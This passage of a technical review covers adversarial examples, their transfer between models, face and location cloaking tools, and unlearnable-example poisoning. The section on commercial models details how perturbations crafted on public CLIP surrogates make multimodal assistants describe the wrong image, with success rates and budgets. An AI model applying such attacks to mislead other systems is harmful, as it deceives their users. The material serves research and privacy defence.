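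By the theorem, an input x with d values has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d. For a 224 by 224 image with pixel values typically around 0.5, this is a change of roughly a third of one level on the 0–255 scale per value, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. Apart from that constant, no smaller distance is possible in general. A single gradient step finds the example with a probability of at least 95%.

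The proof shows that three things are very likely for a network with two classes, which answers according to whether its output H is positive or negative:

- The output at the original image is not large. Its size is at most some constant a.
- The gradient at the original image has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

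The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3 everywhere in that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign of the output flips. The third step amounts to a proof that the network is close to linear around the image, which Goodfellow and colleagues had only assumed.

The assumptions are restrictive. The weights are random, as they are before training begins, so "most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, not to networks in use. The number of layers is fixed, each layer must be narrower than the previous one by a certain factor, and the image must be large enough. The network's non-linear step must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero, though the theorem covers smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar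 ideas to work for ReLU. Other researchers had already proved comparable results for random ReLU networks in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer.

Under these assumptions, a network can be fragile before it has seen any data, so fragile patterns in the data cannot be the only cause of fragility. But the theorem does not explain transfer. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a step along one network's gradient would usually have little effect on the other. Training has to make the networks similar in some way before their adversarial examples can carry over.

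### Features that share space

One possible source of this similarity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers by letting their directions overlap. Suppose the two-number network that stored "fur" and "wheels" must also store "wings". It can space the three directions 120 degrees apart, but then a "wings" signal lowers the readings for "fur" and "wheels" by half its strength, an effect called interference.

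Interference does little harm in ordinary pictures because only a few features are present at once, and a network can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can combine many features that would never occur together. If the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, raising each feature by 0.2 raises the reading for "dog" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. Small effects add up across overlapping features just as they add up across pixels in the addition argument.

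Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Such a network can store more features when fewer are present in each input, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition through the training data. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more an attack could distort its output, except for a dip in vulnerability at the point where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

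Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in real networks, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. They compared versions of ResNet-18 that had different levels of adversarial training. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values down into a small number of active features. The breakdown was more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it directly. Projected gradient descent also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack hardly changed it. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause in the small networks, but they can't say how much it contributes in real ones.

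Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation superposition should produce. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there are classes. To move an input from class s to class t as efficiently as possible under an L2 budget, the perturbation should be proportional to

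Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions for the two classes. Each input value therefore changes according to how well its own class's direction lines up with the difference between those two. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 also changes the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either.

They compared this prediction with perturbations found by projected gradient descent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes compressed into two numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 numbers, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The close match is unsurprising because the network is linear and its gradient is built from the same differences between class directions. When the network had as many numbers as classes, it kept the classes separate, and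 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between networks more often when the structure of the data led the networks to arrange their features similarly. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the input values were independent of one another, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of the attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, part of the arrangement became fixed and transfer rose to 33%. In the third dataset, related classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together. All the networks then learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotations, and 98% of the attacks transferred. Rotations don't affect transfer because the best perturbation depends only on the angles between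 features.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores and measured how an attack affected the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship". When the layer had only two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, these side effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the ones predicted from the overlaps. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-number network, however, classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network. A similar pattern also appeared without the narrow layer when a strong penalty on large weights led the network to use fewer dimensions.

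The paper calls superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a large network that weakness may not be superposition.

### Which explanations compete

The linearity explanation and the theorem are compatible, since both concern how small changes add up across many inputs, regardless of what the data contain. Non-robust features and superposition concern what a trained network is sensitive to. They explain transfer better, because networks trained on similar data can share both.

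The two explanations differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that certain patterns in the data are fragile in themselves and that any accurate model will tend to use them. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the ones that decide the answer. A network with enough room to keep these directions separate should then be much harder to fool, unless fragile patterns in the data also contribute. The artificial task cannot be used to test this because its data contain no fragile patterns. In the vision transformers, attacks within a budget of 2/255 could still succeed when the last layer had one number for every class, although overlaps between classes explained little about these attacks. Superposition in earlier layers may have contributed, so that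 result is not decisive either.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests a way to combine the two explanations. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. This reduced superposition because the network had fewer features to store. The result partly follows from the set-up, since a perturbation of fixed size swamps a weak signal more easily than a strong one. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them. The proposed link is still plausible. If many of the features a network stores in superposition are non-robust, the two explanations describe the same problem.

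The bugs Nakkiran describes are a separate cause of adversarial examples. The examples they produce do not transfer to other models, so they matter less to someone who has to perturb a picture without access to the target model.

### How well perturbations transfer between classifiers

Ordinary attacks fool other models much less reliably than they fool the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares over a hundred methods meant to improve transfer. The table shows how often ResNet-50 and three other ImageNet classifiers misclassified images perturbed for ResNet-50 with a max norm of 16/255.

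| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA, one of the stronger methods | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

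Taking more steps makes the attack almost certain to succeed on the surrogate but less likely to succeed on other models. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum reduces this overfitting by carrying over part of the previous steps' direction, and variance tuning corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. Other methods crop or resize the image at each step or attack several surrogates at once. These methods all make the perturbation depend less on any one gradient, which should favour features that many networks use.

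How well an attack carries over also depends on the target model's design. The same images fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the vision transformer 46.3% of the time. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, and making an unseen model give an answer the attacker chose is harder.

### Transfer to commercial models

The most demanding recent tests involve multimodal language models, which take images and text and reply in words. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make ten such models describe a picture as if it were a completely different one. They computed the perturbations using three public CLIP models as surrogates, without gradients or answers from the ten target models.

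Their method perturbs a source picture so that CLIP's internal description of it moves closer to those of a target picture and its captions, and further from those of the source's own captions. Earlier attacks matched only CLIP's final output, but this one matches several of its last layers. Nie and colleagues had found that descriptions in CLIP and in two open multimodal models were often more alike slightly before the final layer. At each of 300 steps, the program crops the pictures at random and switches off random parts of the surrogates. It favours changes that work about equally well on all three surrogates. One picture takes about four minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card.

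The researchers had each model describe both the perturbed picture and the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. With a max norm of 16/255, the success rate averaged 77.1% across all ten models and ranged from 62.3% to 85.7%. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Four of the ten models have public weights, but the attack did not use them. The perturbations also lowered average accuracy on questions about the pictures from 60.7% to 16.1% on six of the models.

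This success depends heavily on the method. On the same ten models, two older attacks succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time, and the best earlier attack succeeded 65.5% of the time. Success also depends on the number of surrogates, with an average success rate on six models of 81.4% with three surrogates and as low as 60.0% with fewer.

Nie and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but 16/255 is twice the usual research budget, and the average pixel value changed by about nine steps out of 255. Judging by the tests of this budget on human viewers, such pictures keep their visible meaning and may pass as inconspicuous to many people, but they are not indistinguishable from the originals. Smaller budgets work less well:

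| Largest change per value | Average success on six models | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high amount. This makes sense if the error arises when the model converts the image into its internal description, since later reasoning would start from that error.

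In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran a smaller test with 100 pairs of pictures, using eight surrogates and the same budget of 16/255. They also covered parts of each picture and asked an open multimodal model what it saw, to find the regions where a perturbation would matter most. They computed the perturbations without querying the targets and succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They set the threshold for success at a similarity score of 0.3, lower than Nie and colleagues did.

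The two studies' success rates are hard to compare even for the same attack. M-Attack, an earlier method both studies used as a baseline, succeeded 42.8% of the time on Claude 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' test. It succeeded only 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, even though that test had a looser criterion for success. The choice of pictures, surrogates and settings can evidently change the result greatly. Neither study covers the newest models from these companies, but both show that perturbations computed on public models can still mislead commercial systems released in 2026.

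## Turning the attack into protection: cloaking faces

Perturbations that transfer to unseen models can also protect the person in the picture. Someone who posts a portrait may want friends to recognise them but not want a stranger's software to do so. In 2020, the New York Times reported that the company Clearview AI had collected over three billion images from public sources and could recognise hundreds of millions of people. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, counted more than a dozen new tools against face recognition within a year.

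### The owner as attacker

A cloak reverses the usual roles. The person who adds the perturbation owns the picture, someone else wants to run a model on it without permission, and the model's failure is the aim. Zhang and colleagues describe the task with three formulas:

x̃ = T(x)

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

The owner turns the picture x into the published version x̃ with a transformation T, usually by adding a perturbation δ. The difference d between x and x̃ has to stay within a budget ε so that the picture keeps its value to people. F is the unwanted system, and y is the output its operator wants, such as the person's name. Before the picture reaches F, it goes through some processing g, such as a social network's compression, resizing or a deliberate attempt to remove the cloak, and F must still fail to produce y.

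The owner usually knows neither F nor g. An attacker without access to a model's weights can often send it many queries, and a single success may be enough. The owner gets one attempt per photo, since strangers may copy the published version at once, and never learns whether a company's private recogniser failed on it. The owner therefore has to rely on black-box transfer, computing the cloak on surrogate models and hoping that it also works on the company's recogniser.

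### How a recogniser finds a name

Most face recognisers use a single feature extractor for everyone, a network trained on millions of labelled faces so that photos of the same person lie close together in feature space. Wenger and colleagues note that many companies and government agencies buy or license their extractor. The operator runs it on photos of known people and stores the results with their names in a reference database, or gallery. To identify the person in a new photo, the recogniser finds the nearest entry in the gallery and reports a match if that entry is close enough.

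Suppose the feature space has only two dimensions. Alice's ordinary photos lie near (1, 8), but the cloaked ones she has posted lie near (8, 3). A security camera takes an unaltered picture of her, which maps to (1.2, 7.6). This picture is about 8.2 from her cloaked photos in the gallery and only 2.4 from Bea's entry at (3, 6), so the recogniser returns "Bea" or finds no match. But if the gallery also contains one uncloaked photo of Alice at (1, 8), the new picture is only 0.45 from that photo, and the recogniser identifies her no matter how many cloaked photos are in the gallery.

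### Fawkes

Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, the best-known face cloak, in July 2020. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, his doctoral thesis, describes how it works:

1. The program picks a decoy, a different person whose photos lie far from the user's in the feature space of a public extractor Φ.
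2. For each of the user's photos x, it takes a photo x′ of the decoy and searches for the δ that minimizes the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x′). The change has to stay within a budget under DSSIM, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.
3. The user publishes only the cloaked photos.
4. A tracker, meaning whoever runs the unwanted recogniser, collects these photos and trains a model on them. The model learns to associate the user's name with the decoy's part of feature space.
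5. When the tracker later submits an uncloaked photo of the user, the model gives someone else's name.

The decoy does not have to be someone the tracker's model knows, because the model only has to learn to associate the user's name with the wrong facial features. Cloaking is therefore a form of clean-label poisoning, as described in the first section.

The Fawkes paper reports a protection rate of at least 95% regardless of how the tracker trained its model, and 100% in tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The reported rate was still more than 80% when some uncloaked photos had leaked. For that situation, the paper proposes a second account under another name, with photos whose features resemble those of the user's uncloaked photos, so that the model confuses the two identities. The paper acknowledges that cloaks work less well when the tracker's feature extractor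 differs from the one used to compute them. Computing cloaks on an extractor that resists perturbations makes them more effective against other extractors.

### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that Fawkes assumes a tracker who trains a model on each person's photos, whereas the best recognisers match new photos against a gallery. Their own tool, LowKey, has no decoy. It pushes a photo's features as far as possible from where they started, in any direction. Leaving out scaling factors, it looks for the altered photo x′ that maximizes

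average over surrogates of [ ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here f is one of four surrogate feature extractors, and A finds the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels, as a recogniser would. G is a slight blur, so the second term rewards changes that still work after smoothing. The LPIPS term penalizes visible damage. The perturbation has no fixed budget, and α sets the balance between protection and appearance. The search takes small steps, much like projected gradient descent.

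Cloaks worked much better when computed on several surrogates. With a cloak computed on a single extractor, other extractors sometimes still ranked the right person among their 50 closest matches for about half of the photos. With a cloak computed on all four, that figure was at most 5.5% on the eight extractors tested, compared with about 97% without a cloak.

Cherepanova and colleagues then tested both tools on commercial services, where 100 of 530 people cloaked all their gallery photos. The Amazon gallery also contained a million pictures of strangers. The table shows how often each service identified the 100 people from a new, uncloaked photo.

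| Service and test | Unaltered gallery photos | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The figures for the 50 closest matches matter because police often work from a list of suspects. By that measure, Fawkes did almost nothing.

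These results are hard to reconcile with the 100% that Fawkes's creators reported on the same services. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the earlier test used a gallery of only 50 images. The services also change, and Wenger called the contest with them "another cat-and-mouse arms race". NDTV quoted Wenger as saying that Microsoft's service "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images" and that nobody on the team knew why. The team updated Fawkes until it fooled the service again.

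### The tracker moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that there can be no such arms race, because one side cannot take back its moves. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A published photo is final. Once a tracker has copied it, its owner can't replace the cloak with a better one.
2. The tracker chooses a model afterwards, and can run any later model on every photo collected so far.
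3. Faces change slowly. A model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30, so old photos stay useful and the tracker can ignore any that carry newer cloaks.
4. The tracker can study the cloak, but the user can't study the recogniser. A tool for the general public has to be public, while the tracker's model can stay secret.

The first three premises imply that a cloak has to work against every model a tracker might use for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, because the tracker needs only one model that resists it. An improved cloak protects only new photos, so it doesn't help if the old ones are enough to identify the person. The fourth premise implies that the tracker may not have to wait for better models.

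The order of moves is different when someone wears a disguise in front of a camera, such as the printed glasses that fooled a recogniser in a 2016 study. The operator has already chosen a model by then, and the wearer can change the design when the model changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this order favours the person being photographed, although an operator who keeps the footage could still run a better model on it later.

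### Testing the argument

The experiments used over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Each run cloaked all of one celebrity's published photos at the tool's strongest setting, then tested whether the recogniser could identify that person in uncloaked photos. The results are averages over 20 celebrities. With WebFace, an older feature extractor, the recogniser's error rate was 8% for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for those using Fawkes or LowKey.

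In the first experiment, the tracker adapted to the cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public tools on photos of half of the celebrities, then fine-tuned WebFace to name the people correctly in both the original and the cloaked versions. Afterwards, its error rate was no higher for people using cloaks than for anyone else. This fine-tuning is much easier than adversarial training because the perturbations are already fixed. A separate detector, trained on photos of 25 people, found cloaked photos of other people with 99.8% precision and recall. A tracker could use it to discard cloaked photos or single out the people who use cloaks.

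In the second, the tracker knew nothing about cloaks and simply switched to a different feature extractor.

| Cloak | Extractors it misled | Extractors that resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, its own surrogate | The other six |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, its own surrogate, and older ones | MagFace, and CLIP fine-tuned on faces |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All those built for faces, including MagFace | CLIP fine-tuned on faces |

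This is better evidence of weak transfer than of cloaks failing over time. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so neither model came long after the cloak. A test with object classifiers gives more direct evidence about the effect of time. Perturbations computed on four leading models from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. Newer methods may last longer, since Nie and colleagues' perturbations misled commercial systems released in 2026. But they failed on about a quarter of the pictures, and a recogniser may need only one good reference photo.

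Radiya-Dixit and colleagues confirmed that a single uncloaked photo among a person's cloaked ones was enough to break the protection. Updating the tool also didn't make up for photos cloaked with an older version. Fawkes 1.0 alone caused a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, but the rate was only 6% when half the photos carried the older version's cloak. A tracker could also use only photos posted before the first face cloaks appeared, so even a perfect cloak would not protect people who already had clear pictures online by then.

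The photos in these experiments came from curated collections, and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made the tracker's task easier. Other conditions favoured the person with the cloak. Only the recogniser's first guess counted, and the photos were aligned and of a fixed size, so the cloak didn't have to survive a tracker's unknown preprocessing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can protect people, and warn that cloaks may do harm by encouraging cautious people to post photos they would otherwise keep private.

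### The tool makers' response

Fawkes's creators have mostly answered these points indirectly. Before the objection appeared, Zhao told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected "short term countermeasures" but believed tools like Fawkes would keep a significant role in the long run. The order-of-moves argument implies that they would not, because a countermeasure works on every photo the tracker has already stored.

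In their December 2021 survey, Wenger and colleagues write that such tools are built on the assumption that the tracker operates on a large scale and isn't trying to identify one particular person. They accept that current tools will probably fail against a more targeted effort, such as a private investigator's. This limits the claim to large-scale tracking, but the main objection still applies there, because a company can improve recognition for everyone in the gallery at once by replacing its feature extractor.

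The assumption would help more if resisting cloaks made a recogniser less accurate, because a company might not accept extra errors just to recognise a few cloak users. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested this, by running MagFace first and using a more robust model only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for less than 2% of uncloaked photos. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the second model's robustness to cloaks.

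Fawkes's creators have also tried to make cloaks harder to train against. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) says that version chooses its surrogate at random, but the same version failed in the experiments. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might stop a tracker from learning the cloak, though nobody had designed such a tool, and it wouldn't help against a tracker who waits for a better recogniser. Shan's thesis reports that Glaze, the group's later tool for artworks, withstood the same kind of robust training, but this result concerns image generators learning a style and isn't evidence that cloaks can stop recognisers from matching faces.

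The two sides also disagree about the alternative. Wenger told reporters that there will always be a "disconnect" between what the law allows and what people want, and tools like Fawkes help fill the gap. Partial or temporary protection has some value to people who would post their photos anyway. Wenger has since told The Register, in an article reposted by CISO2CISO, that there are challenges with technical defences against face recognition.

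### When the tracker searches for cloaked photos

Fawkes and LowKey corrupt the tracker's gallery. Other cloaks are designed for cases where the tracker already has a photo of someone and searches the web for more. The person cloaks each new picture so that it doesn't match the photo in the gallery. Many recent versions use an image generator to add something natural-looking, such as make-up, instead of faint noise.

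Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, point out that earlier tests of these cloaks never let the gallery change. In their DynTracker strategy, the tracker adds every newly recognised photo to the gallery and searches again. If the tracker recognises one cloaked photo, it can use that photo as a reference to find the person's other cloaked photos. These often resemble one another, because the generator typically uses the same picture of another person as a guide each time. Against this strategy, the leading make-up cloak CLIP2Protect protected fewer than 20% of photos. According to Wenger and colleagues, US border authorities already do something similar, adding photos of foreign travellers taken at entry points to a larger database as reference images.

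Fan and colleagues' own cloak, DivTrackee, picks a different guide picture at random each time and penalizes similarity to the person's earlier cloaked photos. It improved protection by more than 40%. But a person who has already posted many similar cloaked photos can't make those more varied.

### Portraits after ordinary processing

Some portrait cloaks aim to spoil the output of tools that edit a face or turn a photo into a video of the person speaking, instead of fooling recognisers. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight of these cloaks on 100 portraits. They saved each cloaked photo as a JPEG at quality 75 and halved its width and height, much as a messaging app might, whereas earlier tests had usually tried one such change at a time.

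The table compares the tools' output from a cloaked photo with their output from the original. The score is SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, so a higher score means less protection.

| Cloak | Aim | Cloaked photo | After compression and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | Prevent face editing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DF-RAP | Prevent face editing | 0.51 | 0.88 |
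| FaceShield | Prevent face editing | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Prevent face editing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| AdvDM(-) | Prevent talking videos | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Mist | Prevent talking videos | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Prevent talking videos | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Prevent talking videos | 0.47 | 0.70 |

DF-RAP lost the most effect, even though its designers had prepared it for the compression that social networks use. It lost less under compression alone than under compression and resizing together. In the videos, the error in lip movements fell by roughly half for most cloaks. The results varied more than Sun and colleagues suggest in their general conclusion that such cloaks hold up poorly. FaceLock kept much of its effect, while Anti-Forgery and FaceShield had changed the edits only slightly to begin with. According to Sun and colleagues, the losses occur because everyday processing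 preserves what people notice but alters faint detail, where most cloaks put their signal.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, calculated how much resizing alone removes. If a cloak resembles random noise at full resolution, shrinking the photo's width and height by a factor s leaves about 1/s² of its energy. Halving them leaves a quarter, and dividing them by four leaves a sixteenth. Editing tools may shrink a 12-megapixel photo by any factor from 1.7 to 7.1, and the owner doesn't know which. Their method therefore solves

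maximize over δ [ minimum over s of Dₛ(δ) ]

where Dₛ measures how far the cloak moves the editor's internal description of the photo after shrinking by s. Each step improves the cloak at the size where it is currently weakest. On the FLUX.2 family of image editors, the smallest disruption at any tested size was 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the strongest earlier cloak.

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, Guo and colleagues' method protects against an unknown g, with resizing as the main example. It protects less against an unknown F, because it needs access to the image encoder of the editor's family. Guo and colleagues tested only editing tools, so the improvement may not carry over to face recognition.

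### Hiding where a photo was taken

Even a perfect face cloak leaves the rest of the picture readable. Multimodal language models can infer a photo's location from its background, along with what people are doing and other private details. Zhang and colleagues list three cloaks against location inference: VIP (2025), ReasonBreak (2026) and GeoShield (2026). The photo's owner applies the cloak before uploading, and the perturbation varies with the picture's content. It is meant to disrupt the model's visual encoder or the reasoning that leads from visual clues to a place. Zhang and colleagues class ReasonBreak and GeoShield as black-box methods. VIP assumes full access to the target model, which people posting photos rarely have.

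In the formal scheme, y is now a place instead of a name. Location is arguably harder to hide than a face, because the clues can be anywhere in the picture. A model that misreads the architecture may still recognise a road sign or a mountain. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI agents can combine weak clues with web searches and other tools, and recommend judging a cloak by the agent's final conclusion. As with faces, the photo is cloaked first and models can improve afterwards. Buildings and mountains usually change more slowly than people do, so a better model could still locate a cloaked photo years later, although the person may no longer mind by then.

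## Making published data useless for training

Fawkes perturbs one person's photos so that a recogniser learns the wrong features for that person. Related methods try to prevent others from training a useful classifier on a whole collection of images. The owner perturbs the images slightly before publishing them, and a network trained on them then does badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call the perturbed images unlearnable examples.

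The owner would ideally solve this problem:

maximize over δ the average of loss(θ(δ), x, y) on unaltered test images

Here θ(δ) stands for the weights that result from training on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, explain that optimizing δ directly is intractable for a neural network, because each improvement to δ requires tracing its effect through an entire training run. Researchers therefore solve easier problems. The two best-known methods, both from 2021, push the training loss in opposite directions.

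### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, perturb each image so that its training loss becomes as small as possible. They call the perturbation error-minimizing noise and compute it by solving

minimize over θ the average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. The program trains a surrogate network for ten steps, then adjusts the noise on every image with 20 steps of projected gradient descent that lower the loss. It repeats this until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, the whole process takes about 60% as long as ordinary training.

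The method works because a network learns from its errors. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.13, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is 0.13 − 1 = −0.87. If noise raises the probability to 0.99, the slope shrinks to −0.01. The image then has about one eighty-seventh of its former influence on that score, so the network learns little from anything else in the picture.

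Huang and colleagues computed the noise on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. A new ResNet-18 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images classified 94.77% of the test images correctly, compared with 19.93% for one trained on the perturbed images. Other designs trained on the perturbed images had similarly low accuracy, 18.89% for ResNet-50 and 20.25% for DenseNet-121. A second version of the method adds the same noise to every image in a class. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42% and was quicker to compute, but the repeated pattern is easier to discover.

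The perturbation budget is the usual one, which Huang and colleagues considered imperceptible. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) treats this budget as perceptible, based on its own example pictures, and uses 4/255 instead.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Huang and colleagues also tried the opposite, adding ordinary adversarial perturbations to the training images. These came from 20 steps of projected gradient descent against a trained ResNet-18, and they hardly affected a new network's accuracy when each image had its own. Fowl and colleagues then made the same idea work with 250 steps. Their method, error-maximizing noise, solves

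maximize over δ the sum of loss(θ\*, x + δ, y)

where θ\* is a network already trained on the clean images and kept fixed. The perturbed images keep their correct labels. With a budget of 8/255, this noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

A network that does worse than chance has learned something systematic. Fowl and colleagues explain this using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. If the attack perturbs pictures of dogs towards "cat", the pictures contain faint cat features but still have the label "dog". A new network trained on them learns to associate those features with dogs, so it later classifies real cats as dogs.

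Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by perturbing every class towards one particular other class. Networks trained on these images confused exactly the classes that the explanation predicts. In another test, they replaced the correct labels with the ones the original network gave to the perturbed images. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the images contained useful information, but it pointed to the wrong class. A collector can't easily relabel the images this way, because doing so requires the original network.

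The number of attack steps had a large effect:

| Attack steps | Accuracy of a new ResNet-18 on clean images |
|---|---|
| 1 (fast gradient sign method) | 76.35% |
| 50 | 16.53% |
| 100 | 9.87% |
| 250 | 6.25% |

One or a few steps may be enough to fool the original network without adding much of the wrong class's features. Further steps keep raising the loss after the network's prediction has changed, which plausibly strengthens those features until they are easier for a new network to use than the visible object. In evasion, though, extra steps made perturbations transfer less well, possibly because the target is already trained, whereas a new network can learn any pattern shared by thousands of perturbed images.

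This explanation is incomplete, because Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps and the two studies differed in other ways. The number of steps is also not the only factor, since a different loss function with Fowl and colleagues' usual settings left accuracy at 48.40%. Results also varied with the random starting point, and the published figures for the basic version come from one of the better runs. The version with fixed target classes was more stable, and on the full ImageNet dataset it reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% for the basic version. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that error-maximizing noise does less harm when the collector trains for fewer epochs (passes through the data).

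### Noise as a shortcut

During training, both methods give a new network a faint pattern that predicts the label, even though one method makes the training images easier for a network and the other makes them harder. A network that relies on such a pattern instead of the intended content has learned a shortcut. Shortcuts also occur without any attack, such as when a classifier identifies animals by the background of the photograph.

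A collector's network trained on images with error-minimizing noise starts from random weights, so its loss is high at first. The loss becomes small only once the network has learned to classify the images by their noise. After that, learning the visible content can barely reduce the loss further.

Simple noise can also create a shortcut. Huang and colleagues drew one random pattern for each class and added it to all of that class's images. The noise eventually kept a network from learning useful content, although ending training at about the 15th epoch avoided most of the damage. In 2022, Da Yu and colleagues found that the noise from several existing methods was linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier could identify an image's class from the noise alone. They also made effective noise without a surrogate network by drawing random patterns that were easy to separate by class.

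Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, provide the clearest evidence for this account. They used nothing but a linear classifier to compute the noise. Its scores are f(x) = xw, where w holds the weights, and the program looks for the δ that minimizes

λ · loss(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term makes the noise alone predict the label. The second term pushes the linear classifier's probabilities for the published image x − δ towards equality across all classes. λ, set to 0.9, balances the two terms. Because the program subtracts the noise, a network trained on the images learns to associate the negative of a noise pattern with the label.

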